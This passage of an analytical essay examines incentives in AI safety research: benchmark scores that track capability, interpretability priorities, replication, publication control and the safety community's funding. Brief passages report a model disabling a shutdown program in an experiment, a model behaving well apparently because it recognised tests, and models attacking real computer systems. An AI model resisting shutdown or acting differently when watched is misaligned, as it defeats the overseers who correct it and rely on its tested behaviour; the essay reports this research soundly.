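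Later studies support the general worry but make the picture less tidy. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, re-ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, a model reads records of what an agent did and says whether they are unsafe. The correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when the score counted mistakes on safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 when it counted just the safe records. The benchmark's official score had a different fault. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

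2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

which is better than five of the 21 real models whose answers could be scored.

The benchmarks also ranked the same models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came out safest of 18 on a test of harmful tasks, but on another it classified only 4 percent of safe records as safe, the worst result. The first test measures how much of each harmful task an agent completes, so a model can score as safe because it is too incompetent to finish the tasks.

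In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) similarly found, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models, that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often correlated only weakly with each other. Scores on BBQ-accuracy, a popular bias test, had more in common with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet it was often the only bias benchmark that companies reported for their recent models.

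Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing: companies want good publicity, researchers want safety grants, and people assume that anything by a well-known safety researcher or team is safety work. Only the last is about prestige, and they did not measure any of them. The companies' use of BBQ fits commercial interest best, because the test lets them report a better safety score whenever they release a more capable model. But they could also be using it because it is convenient, without meaning to mislead anyone.

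### The appeal of interpretability

Interpretability is the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers, and its reputation is the opposite of routine testing's. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its parts. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind about mechanistic interpretability, says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

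Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability had produced almost nothing useful. They compared large models to the weather, a complex system that nobody forecasts by following each molecule. A model's weights take up terabytes, they argued, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases where danger often arises. They suggested that the field attracts people with "neat aesthetic tastes" and that its funding depended too much on the opinions of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders.

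The argument about size counts against the hope of explaining everything in a model, but it proves less than its proponents thought. A short explanation of one behaviour can be useful even if it doesn't cover the rest of the model, as a doctor can find a broken bone without understanding the whole body.

One of their examples was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept people could understand. Nanda's team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 on this method and then gave it lower priority. The team explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025).

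For months the team had measured how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much the method needed to be useful. The researchers learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on the features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The method did help them discover things they hadn't known to look for.

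Nanda and colleagues also admitted to a "strong bias" among interpretability researchers, themselves included, towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. This is better evidence than the same charge from Hendrycks and Hiscott, because the team was criticising its own work. But like Sutton's remark about building in human knowledge, it concerns what researchers enjoy, and doesn't show that simpler work would have earned them less credit.

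Two cases illustrate the newer preference for simple methods. In an experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a program that was going to shut it down. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they investigated no further. At Anthropic, the model Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on some tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers reduced the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They had to look inside the model to do this, but a simple method was enough, and more complex sparse autoencoders did no better.

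Supporters of the ambitious programme answered that such successes don't replace understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports progress towards simpler and more faithful explanations of how networks compute, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter on the DeepMind post said that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their work would be useful. Nanda and colleagues accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did because they found it appealing. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists practical benefits, including a record-setting image classifier in 2013 and better designs for later models.

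Since then the practical case for interpretability has become stronger. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team moved from its long-held aim of fully understanding networks towards work that could help within about 18 months. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also needed to find out why its models had attacked real computer systems. The claim that interpretability has almost no practical value is therefore out of date, but the teams at both companies now put less weight on complete understanding.

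Intellectual appeal probably explains the early enthusiasm better than commercial interest does. It also helped that small models are cheap to study and that a student can take one apart without a company's help. Companies had their own reasons to fund the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, and Goodfire, which published *On Optimism for Interpretability*, depends on the field's success. The recent change of direction seems to have come from disappointing results and urgent problems. The two teams give these as their reasons, and neither mentions a change in what conferences reward.

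### Work with little claim to novelty

Replication is the clearest case of useful work that the priority rule discourages. In AI security, the rule mainly discourages replications that confirm a defence works, because they give a researcher little to publish. A researcher who re-tests a defence and breaks it has a new result, as the people who overturned those 18 defences did.

Wang and colleagues show why repetition matters even when nobody has made a mistake. Two safety benchmarks seemed to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction in a quarter of the draws. A paper that stopped at seven models could have reported a chance result as a striking finding.

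Many benchmark papers don't give readers enough information to notice this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16 percent of which used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Such estimates usually cost far less than building the benchmark, so expense can't explain why they are missing, and reviewers evidently accepted the papers without them.

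Monitoring has done better. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a particular thought or intention. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works. Anthropic's team now also gives monitoring high priority. Companies need to know what their models are doing, and this need can outweigh a method's lack of glamour, at least for their employees.

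Maintenance and security engineering are harder for universities to do, because someone has to fit a defence into a working product, keep it fast, and update it when the product changes. Zhang writes that showing a system can fail is often an academic problem, while making it robust can become an industrial one. Companies do some of this work but have little reason to describe it in public. One of the reviews in Zhang's sample found no industry defences against several ways of stealing a model, though companies may have such defences and keep them secret.

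Cost and commercial secrecy explain better than prestige why academics publish little about the engineering that protects AI products. A professor who admired this work would still have no product to protect. Prestige could matter more to people who work on a product, because it is hard to write a paper about a year in which nothing went wrong. How much this affects their choices is unknown, since paper counts miss their work.

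### Proposals to change the incentives

Zhang wants more reward for defences but doesn't specify how to provide it. Others have made more definite proposals. Gilmer and colleagues asked that security papers describe a realistic attacker, give at least one real system as an example, and justify any loss of ordinary accuracy. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with capability. Wang and colleagues want safety scores to be accompanied by an explanation of what they measure, how they were calculated and which models were included.

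All of these rely on authors and reviewers to follow a norm, and such norms have a mixed record. The BBQ paper had made clear that one part of the benchmark was only a comparison for the real test of bias, but Google DeepMind still reported that part as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues describe how early research on recognising blurred or damaged pictures used scores that corrected for a model's general ability, but later researchers drifted back to uncorrected scores. In research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, by contrast, people still commonly compare methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer to build the correction into the benchmark, as the measure of calibration error does, so that nobody has to remember it.

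Nanda and colleagues propose that a research team choose a practical test early, try the easiest methods before inventing new ones, and check after about two weeks whether an open-ended project is making progress. They believe these changes have made their own work more useful, but they have no comparison with a similar team that did not make them. Such short deadlines might also end the slow projects that defenders of basic research care about.

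Conferences could also set aside space for work that isn't new. Security research values surprising attacks, but its prestigious conferences already accept "systematization of knowledge" papers, which organise existing research. All 16 of Zhang's reviews are of this type. Conferences could also invite replications, or papers on defences that have survived independent testing. That would give researchers a reason to submit such work, though it might still count for less with hiring committees.

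Companies have changed direction faster. DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams each changed priorities within about a year, which fits the evidence from biomedicine that funding terms affect what scientists study. But a company can redirect only its own staff, and it will tend to choose problems that affect its products.

None of these proposals has had a controlled test in safety research. NeurIPS has shown how to run one by sending the same papers to two committees. Organisers could give one committee the usual instructions and ask the other to judge a defence by the range of attacks it withstands. They could then see whether the instructions changed which papers were accepted. It would take longer to see whether researchers wrote different papers as a result.

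## Who confers status now: companies and the AI safety community

Changing what conference reviewers reward would affect fewer people now than it once would have. AI companies, private funders and readers of online forums also decide whose work gets noticed, and a researcher can build a career in AI safety without publishing at a conference.

### Has the old bias reversed?

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) argue that model size has become a mark of good research. A larger model is often the easiest way to raise a benchmark score, so people who can afford large models win the prizes, permanent posts and funding. Reviewers then come to expect large experiments from everyone. Most university laboratories can't pay for these, so academics rely on companies for computing power and have less reason to question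 an approach that the companies profit from.

They argue that this norm hides how often a small model is good enough. On the tables of data that businesses typically keep, decision-tree methods predict better than neural networks and train much faster. In one study predicting whether surgery would stop patients' epileptic seizures, deep learning did no better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. A robot trained by a person to serve dishes uses a vision network with only 11 million parameters.

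The examples show that many useful tasks don't need scale, but they provide little evidence about general-purpose systems. Varoquaux and colleagues also use a public ranking from 2023 to claim that gains from size level off for language models. Forecasters have since repeatedly underestimated how much such systems would improve. But new training techniques contributed to that improvement, which supports the paper's more modest claim that size is only one of several things that matter.

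*Position*, a paper by Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez that ICML accepted in 2026, makes a similar complaint about reviewers. It describes a "complexity premium", in which reviewers treat large models, elaborate training and intricate theory as signs of depth. Diaz-Rodriguez would rather researchers state an idea, work out what pattern it predicts in real models, and run an experiment just large enough to reveal that pattern.

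Diaz-Rodriguez invents an example in which researchers test whether language models keep more closely to the topic of a prompt as the prompt gets longer. They take passages of 10 to 200 tokens from 200 private documents, give them to several freely available models, and measure how similar each output is to its prompt. A flat or falling trend would refute the idea. As a control, they use an older kind of network that lacks the mechanism supposed to cause the effect. He expects reviewers to ask why the researchers stopped at 200 tokens and didn't test the newest commercial models.

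Varoquaux and colleagues cite a reviewer who wondered whether a paper's problem would disappear with a larger model and more data. Such questions are sometimes fair, because a result at one small size can mislead, as Banko and Brill's grammar programs showed. A reviewer could ask for tests at several modest sizes, which would show a trend and cost much less than testing a large model. Varoquaux and colleagues propose that reviewers never ask for experiments more expensive than those already in the paper. That would protect poorer laboratories but also let through some findings that hold only for small models.

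It isn't clear that the old bias has reversed. Neither paper compares acceptance rates for large and small studies. *Position* criticizes intricate theory as well as large models, which suggests that reviewers may have added a demand for scale while still favoring sophisticated methods. In a sign of movement the other way, ICML's 2025 call for papers explicitly invited application-driven work, which other conferences had mostly left to less prestigious workshops.

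If the bias did reverse, researchers would probably overlook different things. They would publish less about areas where scaling achieves little, and forecasters who relied on their papers would expect too much progress in those areas. Small systems might also seem safer than they are. Varoquaux and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and a US executive order, since repealed, were both based on the assumption that larger systems are more dangerous. Under such rules, a small model trained for one harmful purpose could get too little attention.

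### What companies decide

Sutton attributed the success of large-scale methods to the falling price of computing power. Varoquaux and colleagues reply that the price of computer memory had hardly changed for a decade, while well-known models were doubling in size about every five months. They argue that models grew mainly because companies spent more, which gives those companies a great deal of influence over what counts as leading research.

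Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that many safety researchers think they have to join a company to study the best models. Some feel that work done without access to those models is less relevant. The belief that they have to join a company is only partly true, since some company employees report having little more access than academics. It therefore seems to be about status as well as access.

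Companies also control what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. This affected which projects people started, because few want to spend months on something they may not be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

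Transformer doesn't name either source, and they could be the same person, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Companies do publish some unwelcome findings, as DeepMind did when its interpretability team got disappointing results from sparse autoencoders. But if the two accounts are right, company review can distort the published record in a way the old academic norm did not, because a company's lawyers may object to the finding itself. Academic reviewers who liked new methods marked down a type of work regardless of its results.

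### Recognition inside the safety community

Much of today's safety research grew out of a community that formed outside both universities and companies. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics considered the people worried about existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

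Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how this community produces and spreads its ideas. They treated it as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of arriving at knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where Ahmed worked, they looked at four sites:

1. Online forums and career advice
2. Forecasting of AI progress
3. Safety research
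4. Prize competitions

All four can give a newcomer recognition without a university's help. On LessWrong, the main forum, readers vote on posts and moderators feature the ones they think most valuable. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective and admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. A professional job in alignment isn't enough to get in. Fellowships give newcomers a mentor and a credential. Applications to MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the program is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

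ICLR had given deep-learning researchers new judges within academia, but the safety community created a whole career path outside it.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and government. Their study largely leaves aside parallel communities, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics, or than any young field whose members read the same things and hire each other. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on the study and says that this culture drives much of today's AI research and policymaking. Establishing that would also require measuring the influence of commercial interests and national rivalry.

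A timeline of the field compiled in 2026 sorts 323 documented events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, into 18 research directions. Foundational theory and strategy account for 67 percent of the events up to 2013 but only 6 percent from 2024 onwards. The 67 percent is six events out of nine, and the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly, so the timeline is better evidence of the order in which topics appeared than of how much work each received.

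A topic can also become so widely adopted that people stop seeing it as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, began partly as safety research. Companies then adopted it for nearly all their chatbots. A keyword search found 25 papers on RLHF and related methods from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, and most of the people who wrote them probably didn't think of themselves as safety researchers.

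The timeline's comparison of money and attention is less reliable. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as one would expect from its grants. But those grants came to only about $1 million. That figure leaves out what Anthropic and DeepMind spend on their own teams and the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, so interpretability may not have been short of money.

### The community's own taste for theory

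In 2013 MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematics. Its researchers worked on agent foundations, asking, for example, how an ideal agent should make decisions and how it should reason about mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved.

This work made sense if advanced AI would arrive as Yudkowsky expected, through recursive self-improvement, the process behind the "intelligence explosion" that the AAAI panel had doubted. Researchers might then get no chance to learn from mistakes with weaker systems, so they would need a sound theory beforehand. Experiments on the neural networks of 2013 would have seemed of little use.

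In a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who was sceptical of such a sudden rise, Yudkowsky concentrated on self-improvement because it was an interesting possibility and his most powerful argument. He later acknowledged that he had overlooked a "more boring way" for AI to advance quickly, through scaling and generalisation. He didn't think his arguments about self-improvement were wrong, only that other things had happened first.

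So the best-known figure in agent foundations doesn't seem to have foreseen scaling any better than most academics did. The early believers Gwern named had all built AI systems. Gwern, who wrote for much the same readers as Yudkowsky, also doubted the case for scaling until the results came in.

MIRI's researchers didn't need conference acceptances, citations or university posts, yet they too preferred deep ideas to engineering, which makes it harder to blame academic credit for the doubts. They may have had their own prestige norm, with theorems impressing colleagues more than working programs. Or people who choose research may commonly like elegant explanations, regardless of who judges their work. Evidence from one small community isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

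The AI safety community did much better on risk. Its members took loss of control seriously more than a decade before Hinton and Bengio spoke publicly about it, even though they had not forecast scaling correctly. They started by asking what a very capable system would do, and left open how anyone would build it.

By 2024 MIRI had moved from technical research to communications and policy, and agent foundations had become a tiny share of the safety papers at leading conferences. Some people in the AI safety community now think the theoretical period did harm. In the replies to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a November 2025 LessWrong post, one commenter complained that this period had left people so afraid of advancing AI capabilities that they avoided thinking concretely about alignment. Another answered that studying agents had become more important because language models can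 now produce so many different ones.

### Problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, wrote the post. Dai calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can readily see or understand it, and so are unlikely to release an AI system until the problem is solved. They may release a system despite an *illegible* problem, which is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

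Dai therefore argues that solving a legible problem can do harm, because it removes a reason to wait and leaves less time for the illegible problems. Making an illegible problem legible doesn't have this drawback, and Dai considers it almost as good as solving the problem. Researchers and funders are also more likely to miss, and therefore neglect, problems that leaders can't see.

Suppose researchers will solve an illegible problem in year 8, and extra work on a legible one would move its solution from year 6 to year 4.

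| | Legible problem solved in year 6 | Legible problem solved in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits for the solution | 2 years of use with the illegible problem unsolved | 4 years of use with the illegible problem unsolved |
| Company releases in year 5 regardless | 1 year with both problems unsolved, then 2 with the illegible one | 3 years with only the illegible problem unsolved |

The extra work doubles the period of danger in the first row and makes the world safer in the second. The argument therefore depends on whether leaders wait, and many people who replied doubted that they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies release a system even after someone had shown them a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

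Dai replied by narrowing the claim to problems that do hold up a release. This fixes the logic, but the argument then covers much less safety research. It is also hard to apply, because a researcher would have to guess what a company's leaders will insist on several years from now.

Another objection is that problems often become legible because someone has demonstrated them in an experiment, which is also when researchers can test solutions. Researchers who avoid legible problems could therefore be leaving just when the work gets easier. Dai also mentions a counterargument from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, that solving a legible problem, such as getting today's models to behave, may teach researchers what they need for a less legible one, such as supervising much more capable models.

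One commenter accepted Dai's conclusion for a different reason. This person believed that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. The commenter didn't explain how, but was presumably worried that a model trained to please people may learn to hide its faults from them.

Several readers asked for examples, which Dai had left out because he expected readers to dismiss any truly illegible problem as unreal. Five days later he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes the danger that advanced AI will concentrate wealth and power, the possibility that attack will be easier than defence, and the need for AI systems that are competent at philosophy. The first two are now visible to policymakers, and Dai accepts that some of the problems have become more legible over the years.

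The meaning of "illegible" has also started to drift. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, which introduces an interview with Dai, describes illegible problems as important issues that "aren't on almost anyone's radar". Under Dai's original definition, a problem can be well known among researchers and still be illegible if company leaders don't understand it. The remedies differ because a problem that researchers already understand has to be explained to company leaders, while one they don't understand still has to be worked out.

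It is hard for a community to judge who deserves status for working on illegible problems. One sceptic suggested that more legible problems may also tend to be more important, and that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. Another person, who had given up income to work on illegible problems, asked how anyone could tell people who were making worthwhile things understandable from people who were wasting time. Giving more credit for obscure work would help both groups equally.

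### Speed against outside criticism

The discussion of Dai's post shows what a separate community does well. Within days of posting his argument, Dai had received dozens of replies that identified its weakest assumption and had written a second post in response. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. No reviewer could reject Dai's argument for lacking an experiment, a new method or a large model. The community also kept discussing catastrophic risk for years when most academics avoided it.

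The same discussion shows a weakness, because nobody was responsible for checking whether the post's argument was new. Readers gave the post more than 200 points, and a moderator featured it, saying they had never heard the argument before. Dai was surprised that nobody had written it down earlier. Then a commenter traced its core to a 2023 talk by another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, and to older debates about how to do the most good. Academic researchers of language technology similarly complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the main conferences.

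Outside criticism matters most when researchers already expect a particular answer. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, in which researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. The paper warns that most studies of scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed that dangerous AI was near. AI models have since attacked real computer systems, so the evidence of misbehaviour no longer rests only on worried researchers' interpretations of contrived tests. These attacks don't show that the earlier experiments were sound, and the paper called for more rigour without dismissing the risk.

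Academic review is a limited remedy. The NeurIPS experiments found a lot of chance in its decisions, and Transformer reports that overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews. But when Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't submit to the usual conferences, they mostly gave reasons other than reviewers' tastes: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

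The community is also less independent than its freedom from universities suggests. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It also pays for much of the training of new researchers and, as the article discloses, is Transformer's main funder. Many people move between funders, companies and the organisations that evaluate those companies, and some of them are friends, housemates or spouses.

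Funding can steer which problems researchers choose, just as a conference can. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 about why academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A researcher who relies on one donor doesn't have to satisfy anonymous reviewers, but could lose the whole project if that donor's opinion changes. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the field lost one of its largest sources of money within days.

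Dependence on a few donors has probably lessened since then. In the 2026 timeline, government programmes make up about 44 percent of the roughly $764 million in recorded grants, nearly all of it since 2023. Some of that is money governments have announced but not yet spent. Government funders also have their own preferences, and several now put more weight on security than on the older questions about loss of control.

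In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai worries that a movement to solve problems such as AI-powered manipulation would create people whose "identities, livelihoods, and social status" depend on having good solutions. Such people would find it hard to admit that some of these problems may not be solvable in time. A forum, fellowship or company can give people the same reason as a university to defend the work that made their name.

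Researchers can use both systems. Someone can post an idea on a forum, revise it after a week of criticism, and then submit it to a conference whose reviewers don't share the community's assumptions. Machine-learning researchers already do something similar with preprints. The main drawback is that writing for strangers takes time, and people who expect human-level AI within two years are the least willing to spend it.
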